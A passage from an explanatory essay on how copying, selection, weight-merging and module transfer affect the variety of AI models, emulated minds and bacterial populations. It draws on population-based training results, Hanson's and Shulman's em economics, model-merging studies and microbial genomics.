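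Networks trained with this method outperformed the same number of networks trained without copying. On a set of 3D maze and puzzle games, the average score of the best agent rose from 93% to 106% of human performance, and on four Atari games it rose from 147% to 181%.

Jaderberg and colleagues also drew family trees for two of their populations. In both, all the final networks descended from a single initial one. They explain that each replacement copies only one other network, so the number of initial networks with surviving descendants can fall but never rise. If the ranking of 40 networks never changed, the best one would be expected to take over in about seven rounds. Real rankings change as the networks learn, and several large families lasted a long time before one replaced the rest. The final networks had an effective number of 1 by ancestry, but they were not identical, because each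 kept training after it was copied.

The method worked better with larger populations. With ten networks, it scored slightly below ordinary training on two of the four Atari games, although scores varied widely between runs. With 80, it beat ordinary training on all four, scoring 9,001 against 6,506 on Ms. Pac-Man. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the poor results of small populations to the method being greedy, which means it can settle on a mediocre solution if there isn't enough variety to find a better one.

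Frequent copying makes this worse. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) reports that population-based training can start well but eventually fall behind random search, in which no network is copied. One reason is that repeated cloning reduces variety. Another is that lowering the learning rate often improves a network's score at once, because the network stops exploring and refines what it already does. Networks with higher rates might do better in the long run, but they lose the next comparison and are replaced.

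The rule can also be probabilistic rather than a strict cut-off. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) models a version in which a network's chance of being copied is proportional to the exponential of its score. A network that leads another by one point is about 2.7 times as likely to be copied, whether both scores are high or low, so the selection pressure does not fade as the population improves.

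Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained eight copies of a small model on logic puzzles and compared them with eight that trained independently for the same time. They ran the experiment with carefully tuned settings and again with poor ones. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved late in training by the average model and by the models that ranked highest and lowest on a separate set of puzzles.

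| Training method | Average | Highest-ranked | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned settings, independent | 75.4 | 78.0 | 73.0 |
| Tuned settings, copying only | 77.7 | 77.8 | 77.5 |
| Tuned settings, copying and changed settings | 77.6 | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| Poor settings, independent | 40.9 | 45.9 | 26.7 |
| Poor settings, copying only | 70.1 | 70.5 | 69.7 |
| Poor settings, copying and changed settings | 76.4 | 76.7 | 75.8 |

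With tuned settings, copying hardly improved the top model. Most of the gain came from lower-ranked models, and the gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked models shrank from 5 points to 0.2. With poor settings, copying prevented most of the collapse, but the population reached 76% only when the program also varied the settings.

A population can also look better for reasons unrelated to selection. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), eight learners that shared one learner's training budget and copied from each other retained old skills better than the other reinforcement-learning methods. But each received only an eighth of the usual number of updates. On two simple control tasks, a single learner given equally few updates learned and retained about as much without any selection.

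### Hanson's clans

Hanson applies the idea of copying the best to a whole labour market. Today, an outstanding surgeon can operate on only so many patients, so hospitals also employ good and average ones. If surgeons were ems, a hospital could rent more hardware and run another fully trained copy of the outstanding surgeon.

Competition between copies then pushes wages down. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes how somebody profits by making another copy of an em as long as it earns more than its hardware costs, so copying continues until wages equal those costs. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of about four of hardware costs once 1,000 competing humans have been scanned and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are available.

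At such wages, an em that produces 10% less than a rival on the same hardware cannot afford the rent that the rival can. Hanson concludes that most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans, and that typical ems would be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. Each of these clans would go by a single name, such as "John", and they would know each other very well. They would also discriminate against rarer clans, making it harder for newcomers to compete.

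### Why a thousand clans and not one

If different minds are best at different jobs, the best mind overall will not take every job, even when minds are easy to copy. Suppose four minds can each do three tasks, and each mind produces the following amounts per hour of hardware.

| Mind | Programming | Contracts | Teaching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | **12** | 5 | 6 | 23 |
| Ben | 6 | **9** | 8 | 23 |
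| Cleo | 4 | 7 | **11** | 22 |
| Dev | 11 | 8 | 10 | 29 |

Employers run Ada for programming, Ben for contracts and Cleo for teaching. Dev has the highest total by far and is second at everything, but nobody runs Dev. In a human economy, Dev would easily find work because Ada's time is limited. Here the hardware is limited, and an hour of it produces more programming running Ada than running Dev.

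Leaving ties aside, each task has one winner, so there can be at most as many surviving clans as distinct tasks. There are fewer if one mind wins several tasks. For example, if a fifth mind, Eve, produces 13 at programming, 10 at contracts and 7 at teaching, only Eve and Cleo survive. The clans can also differ in size. If programming takes up 80% of the hardware, contracts 15% and teaching 5%, the effective number of clans among the three original winners is only 1.5.

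A thousand surviving clans therefore require at least a thousand kinds of work, and enough differences in talent for different minds to excel at them. Hanson's assumption that engineers can make only a limited set of tweaks to an em matters here. If they could add 2 units to Dev's output at every task but could not do the same for the others, Dev's clan would take all three jobs. Designers of AI systems may have much more freedom than Hanson's engineers, in which case one AI could be the ancestor of the best programmer, the best lawyer and the best teacher.

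The number of distinct tasks could also shrink. Hanson expects his more competitive economy to offer less product variety. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of speculative notes about a world of human clones, predicts that product variety would fall by orders of magnitude because making the same things for everyone is cheaper. A clan that is best at serving an unusual taste disappears if no customers have that taste anymore.

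Large clans may have another advantage because they learn more about themselves. The notes describe schools whose teachers have taught thousands of nearly identical pupils and know in advance what each will misunderstand. Shulman similarly says that some training methods for ems will work only on the mind they were developed for. A clan of a million can spread the cost of such research over far more members than a clan of ten. A common mind could therefore outcompete a rare one with more raw talent, because more is known about how to train it.

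Cloning can also preserve variety that sexual reproduction would reduce. The children of an exceptional person tend to be closer to average than their parent, and some talents may depend on a whole combination of genes, which a clone would inherit but a child almost never does. If some jobs reward one extreme of a trait and others reward the opposite, a population of clones could have fewer average members and more outliers than ours.

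### Groups of copies as units of selection

The productivity of an emulation, or em, varies with fatigue, boredom and distraction. An owner could save an em at its best moment, run a fresh copy of that state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. An em that fears deletion would resist, but a member of what Shulman calls a superorganism, a group of related ems who will sacrifice themselves for shared aims, would accept it. He thinks competition would favour such groups.

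The same willingness would speed up improvement. A group could practice truncation selection on its own copies by putting thousands or millions of them through different kinds of training, testing them, using the best as the template for the next generation and deleting the others with their consent.

The other advantage is trust. The group can test one saved mind exhaustively, by staging situations and inspecting its software directly, and then rely on every copy to start with the same loyalties. Members also agree to be deleted before experience changes their values much. Such a group could keep a valuable innovation to itself without patent law, because no member would sell it. Shulman argues that in a perfectly competitive market, even a modest advantage like this would let superorganisms outbid self-interested ems for hardware.

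Biologists are often sceptical of selection between groups because a selfish member usually does better than its selfless companions, and its offspring take over the group from within. Groups of exact copies avoid this problem as long as the copies stay alike. Their members all have the same inherited dispositions, so selection can act only on heritable differences between groups, not within them.

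Keeping the copies alike means losing what they have learned, as constantly resetting an AI does. Hanson considers a similar practice, in which ems make copies that last no longer than a workday. He thinks these copies would be two or three times cheaper but would give up the chance to learn from their tasks. Superorganisms should therefore do best at routine work and worse at jobs where experience accumulates. Shulman acknowledges that regulation could also hold superorganisms back, but he expects countries that ban them to fall behind those that don't.

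Selection between groups can favour varied ones. Hanson expects whole teams of ems to be copied together, and Patel imagines a company copying a small team with complementary skills to work on a thousand projects. If the operator ranks teams rather than individual minds, and the best team consists of eight different minds, a thousand copies of it contain all eight types in equal numbers, whereas copying the best individual would leave only one type.

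### Selection for willingness to be copied

An em's fitness is the number of copies others offer to make of it multiplied by the fraction of those offers it accepts. A mind that refuses to be copied therefore cannot form a large clan, however talented it is. Suppose that in each round employers offer to make 12 copies of one em and 10 copies of a slightly less able one. If the first accepts half of the offers and the second accepts all of them, the first leaves 6 copies and the second leaves 10. If every copy then gets the same offers and accepts them at the same rate as its original, the second em's copies outnumber the first's by almost thirteen to one after five rounds.

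Willingness depends partly on beliefs about personal identity. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. People in the first group might be more willing ems, although the survey asked about replacement by a single successor, not about running alongside a thousand copies. Others might agree for the sake of a cause, as a soldier might. Shulman expects the best candidates to combine productivity with suitable values and views about identity.

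The attitude may also strengthen with each generation. Shulman imagines an em, A, that cares only about its own future selves and is about to split into B and C. A cares about both equally, so it would prefer them to care about each other and has reason to train that attitude into them before the split.

When a company owns an AI system, the company mostly decides whether to copy it. Whatever makes copying easy, such as a permissive licence or low running costs, would then take the place of willingness. A mediocre model that anyone may run could outnumber an excellent one that its developer keeps on a few guarded machines.

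### When the winner was only lucky

Everything so far assumes that the operator can tell which mind is best. Suppose instead that 1,000 minds are equally good, each solving half of all problems in the long run, and the operator gives each a different random set of 100 problems. Scores will typically differ from 50% by about 5 percentage points, and the top score will be about 66%. If the operator then fills the cluster with copies of the top scorer, the cluster will still solve 50% of problems in the long run, and the operator will have discarded the other 999 minds.

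If the minds really differ, the winner is usually good, but its true success rate is seldom as high as its score. If true success rates also vary by 5 points around the same 50% average, the winner scores about 73%, but half of its lead over the average is luck and its true rate is about 61%. The best mind in the cluster has a true rate of about 66%, and the operator has probably deleted it. Every copy of the winner also shares any flaw that the test missed.

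How much harm this does depends on how quickly the operator acts. Under the rule that keeps the top tenth, a mind that scored well by luck gets ten copies, which are all tested again in the next round. If they are no better than the rest of the population, each has a one-in-ten chance of being kept, so on average only one survives. Retesting corrects for this luck as long as there are rivals to compare the copies with. Once copies of one mind fill the cluster, ranking them can't expose the mistake, because identical copies differ in score only by luck.

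Miller and Goldberg's *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* models how noise from imperfect tests changes selection pressure and delays convergence in tournaments. Its predictions held on a simple problem in which fitness is the number of ones in a string. The delay does not preserve variety, because drift continues in the meantime.

Xu and colleagues designed their method for noisy tests. They ranked their puzzle-solving models on 229 puzzles, so solving seven more by luck would raise a model's score by 3 points. Only 5 points separated the highest- and lowest-ranked independent models on the final test. Their program therefore considers changes only for models in the bottom quarter. If such a model is moderately behind the leader, the program changes its settings but not its weights. It overwrites the weights only when the gap is large.

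Copying a lucky performer can be worthwhile if its luck led it to learn a real skill. A game-playing network may find a hidden reward by accident early in training and learn how to reach it again. Jaderberg and colleagues list the rapid spread of such discoveries among the benefits of their method. Doulazmi and colleagues found that copying the luckier learners could greatly improve results even when all the networks used the same settings. The operator has to work out whether luck changed what a mind can do or only raised its score.

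Exact copying makes this easier, because an operator can test many copies of the same mind. In the example with 1,000 minds, the operator could shortlist the top 20 and give 25 copies of each a fresh set of 100 problems. Averaging over the 25 copies reduces the typical error from 5 points to 1 and takes only half as much work as the first round of tests. A sports coach can't run the same athlete through 25 independent trials in one morning. But averaging reduces only random error. If the test rewards a trick that is useless in the actual job, all 25 copies will use it, and the operator will be very confident in the wrong choice.

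## Merging two minds into one

Copying only the best performer discards whatever its rivals did better. For example, a cluster of eight programs might answer customers' questions. Each program has a search module, which finds relevant documents, and a writing module, which turns them into an answer. Each starts out answering 4 questions a minute. One team improves the search module in four of the programs, which adds 4 questions a minute and brings each to 8. Another team improves the writing module in the other four, which adds 2 and brings each to 6.

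If the operator clones the fastest programs, all eight soon have the better search module and none has the better writing module. A program with both would answer 10 questions a minute. If the operator only clones, someone has to reinvent the writing improvement in a program that already has the search improvement. If such improvements turn up once in a thousand rounds, that will take another thousand rounds on average, while putting both existing modules into one program takes a single round.

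### Clonal interference

Biologists call this kind of competition between improvements clonal interference. *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a review of laboratory work on microbes, describes how researchers have observed it by sequencing whole populations at intervals. Lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, one of them wins, and the good mutations in the others go extinct. Sex can prevent this loss because a child can inherit one good mutation from each parent. Ronald Fisher and the geneticist Hermann Muller proposed this as an advantage of sex, an idea now called the Fisher–Muller argument.

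*Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations* (Cooper, 2007) tested the argument on the bacterium *E. coli*, which normally reproduces by dividing. Some lines carried a ring of DNA that lets one bacterium pass parts of its chromosome to another, and the rest carried a disabled version. Half of the lines lacked a DNA repair gene, which raised their mutation rate about thirtyfold. Cooper let eight lines of each kind evolve for 1,000 generations and measured how much their fitness had risen.

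| Mutation rate | Gain with recombination | Gain without |
|---|---|---|
| High | 43% | 32% |
| Low | 32% | 29% |

Recombination added 11 percentage points when mutations were common and only 3 when they were rare. The Fisher–Muller argument predicts this difference, because a population with few mutations rarely has two improvements to combine.

Cooper also tracked mutations in a single gene that spread in six of the lines with a high mutation rate. These mutations took an average of 300 generations to spread through the four lines that could recombine and 900 in the two that could not. In those two, bacteria with the mutation were at first 3.4% and 4.6% fitter than their contemporaries without it, but later they were 2.6% and 0.1% less fit. Their fitness relative to the original ancestor had not changed, but their competitors had acquired other beneficial mutations. Harmful mutations on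 the same chromosome could also slow the spread of a beneficial one, but Cooper points out that they would reduce its advantage by a constant amount, whereas here the advantage disappeared over time. Six lines is a small sample, but the reversal is good evidence of interference.

Recombination can also separate a good mutation from bad ones. Biologists followed yeast populations for about 1,000 generations. In asexual populations, some harmful mutations became universal because they were linked to beneficial ones. The biologists found no harmful mutations that became universal this way in populations that had sex every 90 generations.

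### Averaging and recombining

Merging can mean averaging the parents or taking whole parts from each, and the two methods affect variety very differently. For example, suppose the operator merges the eight programs in random pairs, replaces all of them with the successors and applies no selection. The figures below are averages because the results would vary by chance.

If a successor's speed is the average of its parents' speeds, the first round produces two programs that answer 8 questions a minute, four that answer 7 and two that answer 6. The mean is still 7, but the variance has fallen from 1 to 0.5, and it halves again in every later round. After ten rounds, the variance is 1/1024, and nearly every program answers between 6.9 and 7.1 questions a minute.

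Fisher proved in *The Nature of Inheritance*, the first chapter of his 1930 book, that averaging two parents halves the variance of any trait if they pair at random. Let x and y be the amounts by which two parents differ from the population average. Their child differs from it by (x + y)/2, so the variance among children is the mean of (x² + 2xy + y²)/4. In random pairs, xy averages zero, while x² and y² each average V, the parents' variance, so the children's variance is V/2.

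Darwin believed that inheritance worked roughly by blending, and wrote in 1842 that free crossing makes a breed uniform. In 1867, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin used this to object to natural selection, arguing that ordinary traits would swamp a rare useful one. Charlesworth and Edwards (2018) note in *A century of variance* that selection needs heritable variance, and blending removes it very quickly. Fisher calculated that, under blending, new mutations would have to replace half the variance every generation, and less than a thousandth of it could be ten generations old.

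The objection doesn't apply to genes because they are discrete. A child gets a particular version of a gene from a parent and can pass it on undiluted. The operator can copy modules the same way, picking a parent at random for each successor's search module and picking again for its writing module. After the first round, out of every eight programs, one has both improvements and answers 10 questions a minute, three have only the better search module, three have only the better writing module, and one has neither and answers 4.

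| Round | Variance with averaging | Variance with recombining | Share with both improvements when recombining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 18.8% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 4.5 | 21.9% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 5.0 | 25.0% |

Recombining changes only how the modules are combined, so each improved module stays in half of the programs throughout. At the start, every program with a good search module had a poor writing module and vice versa, so their speeds were close together. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* describes recombination as speeding up adaptation by breaking up such negative associations. The effective number of types rises from 2 to 3.2 after one round and approaches 4 with more rounds. An operator can then select a program that answers 10 questions a minute, whereas averaging never produces one that answers more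 than 8.

(The effective number of types is a poor guide to averaging. After ten rounds, the programs could have any of 1,025 different speeds, and a count that treated each as a type would show a great deal of variety where there is almost none.)

Discrete inheritance does not protect variety from selection or chance. According to Fisher, chance alone takes 1.4n generations to halve the variance in a population of n animals. That is twice as long as for n programs in a randomly refilled cluster, because animals carry two copies of each gene.

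The example also assumes that the modules work equally well in any combination. If the better writing module relies on the old search module's way of sorting documents, a program that combines it with the new search module might be slower than either parent. Cooper notes that genes, too, may be useful only alongside certain others. Recombining breaks up such combinations, which cloning would keep intact.

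### How engineers merge neural networks

A neural network is a long list of weights, and the simplest way to merge two networks is to average the lists number by number. Engineers commonly fine-tune a general-purpose network, called the base model, which means training it further for a particular task. They often do this several times with different settings and keep the version that scores best. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues showed that averaging the versions could give a better network, which they called a model soup. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that companies often use this method to produce their best-performing models.

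Unlike the averaged programs, a soup (a network made by averaging the weights of several others) can outperform every network that went into it, because a network's performance is not a simple sum of its weights. But if a population of networks merges in random pairs, the variance of every weight still halves each round, whether the networks get better or worse, and averaging all of them at once leaves a single successor.

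Engineers can also merge a network with earlier versions of itself. *Extra-Merge* (2026) reviews previous work in which averaging recent snapshots from one training run let networks reach a target performance in much less time. Networks trained at high learning rates gained the most because they explored more between snapshots, and averaging only helps when the snapshots differ.

Averaging also weakens what each network has learned. An alternative is to add task vectors, the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. For example, suppose a base model has just two weights, 1.0 and 2.0. Fine-tuning on maths changes them to 1.4 and 2.0, so the maths vector is (+0.4, 0). Fine-tuning on law changes them to 1.0 and 1.7, so the law vector is (0, −0.3). Averaging the two networks gives 1.2 and 1.85, which keeps half of each change, while adding both vectors to the base gives 1.4 and 1.7, which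 keeps both changes in full.

Merging two networks works like exchanging discrete parts as long as the tasks change different weights. If training on maths raises a weight by 0.4 and training on law lowers it by 0.4, the changes cancel and the merged network keeps neither. Real task vectors overlap, so much of the research on merging is about reducing this interference. One method, DARE, randomly drops some of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate.

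No merging method works best in every case. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) merged networks adapted to particular languages with networks trained to follow instructions. Plain weighted averaging gave the best results in most combinations of language and task but the worst for Basque, the language with the least training data. Another method left the merged network unable to translate into Galician or Catalan. Giving the language-adapted network more weight tended to make the merged network worse at following instructions.

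Nobody can predict the best recipe, so engineers search for it. A recipe might specify how much of each parent to use in each of a network's 32 layers. In 2024, Akiba and colleagues automated the search with an evolutionary algorithm, which builds a network from each recipe, tests it and varies the recipes that did well, without changing the parent networks.

### Why the parents need a common ancestor

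All these methods work best on closely related models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that averaging language models that had each been trained from scratch produced a model that scored close to random guessing on standard tests. Averaging models that had continued training after the initial phase worked slightly better than an ensemble, which runs all the models and averages their predictions.

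One reason is that a network's neurons have no fixed order. Suppose the first neuron in a tiny letter-recognition network responds to curves and the second to straight lines, while in another network the order is reversed. Both networks work equally well, because swapping two neurons along with their connections does not change the output. But averaging the networks produces two neurons that each respond half to curves and half to lines, so the merged network cannot tell curves from lines. A layer of 1,000 neurons has more than 10^2,567 possible orders, and two networks trained from different random starting points are very unlikely to settle on the same one.

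Fine-tuned versions of one base model mostly keep its arrangement of neurons. Engineers can try to match up the neurons of unrelated networks before merging them, and *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) cites several methods for this. But according to *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026), most merging methods require the networks to share a base or at least a compatible structure.

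Researchers often explain the problem with a landscape in which height stands for a network's error. A good network is at the bottom of a valley. If two networks are in the same valley, the point halfway between them is also low, but if they are in different valleys, it may be on the ridge between them. Networks with a common ancestor usually share a valley, but according to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning them with very different learning rates can move them into separate valleys.

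A network therefore belongs to something like a species, a group of relatives with which it can usefully merge. Engineers who want to merge their work with other people's have a reason to start from the same base.

### Breeding models that compete for questions

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, has run some of the clearest experiments on merging and variety. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) kept an archive of models and repeatedly merged pairs of them. For each merge, the program picked a random point in the list of weights and a random mixing ratio. At a ratio of 80 to 20, the first parent contributed 80% of the mix before that point and 20% after it. At 100 to 0, everything before the point came from the first parent and everything after it from the second, and at 50 to 50 the successor was an even blend throughout. The successor entered the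 archive only if it performed better than the worst model there.

To keep the archive varied, the method limits how many points each test question can supply. Where answers are simply right or wrong, the models that get a question right share one point. Ten models that all solve the same question get 0.1 each, while a model that is alone in solving another gets a whole point. A specialist that solves one such question therefore outranks a model that solves five questions everyone else can also solve. In symbols, a model's fitness is

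Σ c s / z

where the sum runs over the questions, s is the model's score on a question, z is the total of all the models' scores on it and c is the number of points available.

The program chooses the first parent by this fitness and the second by an "attraction" score. For parents A and B, attraction is

Σ (c / z) × max(s_B − s_A, 0)

so the best partner does well on the questions that the first parent fails, especially if few other models can answer them.

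In the first experiment, Abrantes and colleagues bred small networks to recognise handwritten digits, starting from random weights. They compared their method with a plain genetic algorithm, which had no limit on points. For the first 12,000 steps, the plain algorithm did better with merging than without it, but then it settled on a worse solution. They explain that merging benefits from variety but also uses it up. With the limit on points, their method kept the archive varied for longer and reached much higher accuracy than the other merging methods. Weakening the competition for points or shrinking the archive made the method settle earlier on worse solutions.

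They then merged two language models with 7 billion weights each, both based on Meta's Llama 2. One specialized in school mathematics and the other in shopping on a simulated website. Each method could test 1,000 candidates, and the figures for merged models are averages over three runs.

| Model or method | Maths | Shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths specialist | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping specialist | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
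| Full method | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| Full method without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| Full method without the random split point | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| Plain genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| Search for the best mixing ratio in each layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

The plain algorithm collapsed its whole archive onto a single solution. In the full method, competition for points delayed this convergence but did not prevent it. Variety rose at first, then declined slowly as weak models disappeared and their successors accumulated the specialists' strengths.

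Abrantes and colleagues describe both attraction and the split point as crucial. The table supports this for the split point, but attraction added only half a point here, less than the variation between runs. Attraction made a clearer difference in a version of the digit experiment that began with one specialist in the digits 0 to 4 and another in 5 to 9.

The merged model is also a weaker competitor than its average suggests. Its score was almost half below the maths specialist's and slightly below the shopping specialist's. Sending each question to the right specialist would give an average of 81.6. Like Dev in the earlier example, who was second at everything, the merged model would get no work if employers could divide the jobs. It would be useful for a job that needs both skills at once, or on a machine with room for only one model.

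The image generators in the third experiment did better. Abrantes and colleagues merged a model trained on Japanese prompts with three trained mainly on English ones, all with the same architecture. The merged model scored 84.9% on a measure of how well pictures matched real photographs of the described scene, compared with 84.0% for the best parent. The merged model also responded well to English prompts, although the program had used only Japanese prompts to select it. A merged model can beat all its parents at the same job, but an operator who then copies it everywhere loses the parents.

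Abrantes and colleagues suspect that models evolving together are under strong pressure to stay compatible, because a model that drifts too far can no longer merge with the others to produce a working model, and so stops improving. They have not tested this. The argument would hold only where merging is the main source of improvement, because engineers can keep training a model that cannot be merged.

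### Coalescing minds

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) propose gradually merging two people's minds by making many connections between their brains. This would reverse an operation in which surgeons cut the bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain, after which patients seem to have two separate streams of consciousness. Connecting the brains directly seems easiest to Sotala and Valpola, but they prefer to link them through an "exocortex", an artificial extension that each brain learns to use as part of itself. The merged mind could then have several trains of conscious thought at once. If both minds were uploads, software could connect neurons in one to neurons in the other.

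The merged mind could notice things that neither original could. An economist and a physicist might each know half of a useful analogy without knowing that the other half exists, so neither would think to ask the other. Merging could also solve trust problems, because if two minds fully share their goals, neither has a reason to leave the work to the other.

Many minds would refuse to merge because they might have secrets, fear losing their identity, or suspect that an enemy had built the other mind to sabotage them. Two communists might merge and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. As with willingness to be copied, selection could favour the minds that don't object. Sotala and Valpola think that such "coalescence-ready" uploads might dominate if merging gives them a competitive advantage, and that most people would then care little about preserving a separate identity.

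Sotala and Valpola also describe a more limited kind of merging, in which minds share memories and skills but keep their own goals. At the extreme, every mind would know almost everything that any mind knows, and only their core preferences would distinguish them. Those preferences might remain as varied as before. They acknowledge that this depends on whether knowledge can be transferred without also transferring preferences. A neural network encodes both in its weights, and averaging those weights does not separate them.

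Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a company in which a central AI sends out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn. It could absorb this through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to its weights. If the company restarted every copy from the updated central AI each night, the copies would start each day identical and diverge by evening. The central AI would keep everything it had absorbed, but no copy could spend more than a day developing a different approach.

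### When merging reduces variety

The choice of partners affects the outcome as much as the choice between averaging and recombining. Under Fisher's general formula, averaging multiplies the variance by (1 + r)/2 each round, where r is the correlation between partners. Random pairing, where r is zero, therefore halves the variance each round. If r is 0.5, three quarters of the variance remains.

Pairing programs with complementary strengths makes r negative. If the operator pairs every program that has the better search module with one that has the better writing module, r is −1, and averaging makes all eight programs identical after one round. If the same pairs are recombined instead, one round produces all four combinations in equal numbers and raises the variance from 1 to 5. A rule like Sakana's attraction score can therefore reduce or increase variety, depending on how much the successors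 blend their parents' weights.

Averaging, however, requires common ancestry, which keeps partners similar. If half of a population descends from one base model and half from another, repeated averaging makes each family uniform but leaves the two families different. The effective number of designs falls to 2 and stays there until selection favours one family. With better methods for aligning the neurons of unrelated networks, averaging could reduce the two families to one.

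Fisher's result also assumes that children replace their parents, as they eventually must among animals, but software parents can keep running. If averaged successors fill a tenth of the cluster each round and exact copies fill the rest, the variance falls by 5% a round instead of 50%, and 60% of it is left after ten rounds. Sotala and Valpola similarly suggest that people who are afraid of losing themselves could copy their minds first and let only the copies coalesce.

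## Sharing modules between lineages

Horizontal transfer changes less than merging does, because an existing mind receives one part from elsewhere and otherwise stays as it was. Bacteria routinely acquire DNA this way. They take up loose DNA, receive it from viruses, or get it from a neighbour on a plasmid, a small piece of DNA separate from the main chromosome. A bacterium can thus acquire antibiotic resistance from a quite different lineage.

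The effect on variety depends on how often genes move between bacteria. Suppose a mutation lets one bacterium digest a new sugar. If genes rarely move, only its descendants have the mutation, and as they displace other strains, the rest of their genome spreads too. Biologists call this a genome-wide sweep. If genes move often, the mutation reaches other strains before the first strain has displaced them. In this case, called a gene-specific sweep, nearly every bacterium ends up with the mutation, but the rest of their genomes remain varied.

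### Evidence from bacteria

In an early and influential test, *Population Genomics of Early Events in the Ecological Differentiation of Bacteria* (2012), Shapiro, Friedman and colleagues sequenced 20 strains of the ocean bacterium *Vibrio cyclitrophicus* from two habitats, 13 associated with large particles in seawater and 7 with small ones. The 725 single-letter differences that perfectly separated the two groups lay in 11 patches of the genome, and three of those patches held more than 80% of them. At another 28,744 positions, the variants were mixed across the two habitats. A recent genome-wide sweep in each habitat would have left differences between the groups all along the genome.

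An ancient genome-wide sweep could have left a similar pattern if later gene exchange had blurred everything except those patches. Shapiro and colleagues think this is less likely because the strains from one habitat were unusually alike in most of the large patches, as expected if a fragment had arrived recently and spread fast. *Sympatric Speciation*, a follow-up on the same bacteria, concludes that the fragments probably came from more distant relatives.

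The unit that spreads can be much larger than a gene. Five of the seven small-particle strains shared a recent version of one of the bacterium's two chromosomes, while their other chromosomes remained varied. *What Is Speciation?* reports that the regions that differ between two populations cover about a third of the genome in *Sulfolobus*, a microbe from another branch of life, compared with about 1% in *Vibrio*. A larger fragment removes more variety as it spreads through the population.

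These findings were puzzling because mathematical models suggested that bacteria exchange genes too rarely to separate even a moderately useful gene from its genome. *Gene-specific selective sweeps in bacteria and archaea caused by negative frequency-dependent selection* offers viruses as a possible explanation. Selection is frequency-dependent when a type's fitness depends on how common it is. If viruses do the most damage to whichever strain is common, a strain with a useful new gene cannot take over completely, and the gene has time to reach other strains.

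Later studies of human gut bacteria have found both kinds of sweep. Wolff and Garud (2025), in *Gene-specific selective sweeps are pervasive across human gut microbiomes*, looked for DNA fragments that had spread between strains and carried slightly harmful mutations with them. Such mutations are normally rare, so finding the same set in distantly related strains suggests that they spread with a beneficial variant nearby. They detected more than 300 gene-specific sweeps in about 30 species. Many involved genes for digesting carbohydrates, and one was at a site that helps bacteria digest maltodextrin, a synthetic starch that has recently become common in industrial food.

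Yu, Strachan and colleagues (2026), in *Genome-wide sweeps create ecological units in the human gut microbiome*, searched for the opposite pattern. After excluding DNA exchanged between strains, they looked for clusters of near-identical genomes that were more than five times as far from their closest relatives outside the cluster as from each other. They confirmed 124 genome-wide sweeps in 66 roughly species-level groups of bacteria. Some of these sweeps had spread across continents within a century.

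Yu and colleagues found similar rates of gene exchange in groups with and without genome-wide sweeps, though they had expected groups that exchange genes often to have fewer sweeps. Among the ordinary gut residents, sweeps occurred across a 400-fold range of exchange rates. The researchers infer that selection is often strong enough for a whole genome to take over even where genes are exchanged frequently. *Rethinking evolutionary inference in metagenomic time series*, a recent review, says that gene-specific sweeps seem to be more common in nature but that biologists still disagree about the proportions.

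Variety can also survive without any transfer. *Glyphosate-based herbicide exposure triggers genetic adaptation but not diversity collapse* describes freshwater bacteria that adapted to a weedkiller while keeping much of the variety within each species. Gene-specific sweeps might explain some of the cases. Alternatively, several strains may already have had resistance genes and increased together.

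### Five lineages and one module

Suppose a large cluster runs five lineages of programs, A to E, in equal numbers. Every program has ten modules, each lineage has its own version of each module, and all the lineages are equally fit. Then A's engineers write a better translation module, and programs that have it leave 10% more copies per round.

If programs can get the module only by inheriting it, A gains 10% on each of the other lineages every round. Its share rises from 20% to 97% after 50 rounds and 99.97% after 100. The effective number of lineages falls from 5 to 1, and so does the effective number of versions of every module. A's other nine modules are no better than the other lineages' versions, but they spread because programs inherit them along with the tenth.

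If every lineage can install the module immediately, all five get the same 10% and keep their shares, so the effective number of lineages stays at 5. The translation module now has only one version, but each of the other nine modules still has five. Average fitness reaches 1.10 in a single round, whereas inheritance takes about 50 rounds to get close to that.

Real transfers fall in between, because the other lineages need time to find the module, test it and make it work. The table shows the effective number of lineages if B, C, D and E all install it after a delay. Once they have installed it, the five lineages are equally fit again and their shares stop changing.

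| Delay before the others install the module | Lineages left if the module gives a 10% advantage | Lineages left if it gives a 1% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 rounds | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 25 rounds | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| 50 rounds | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| 250 rounds | 1.0 | 1.7 |

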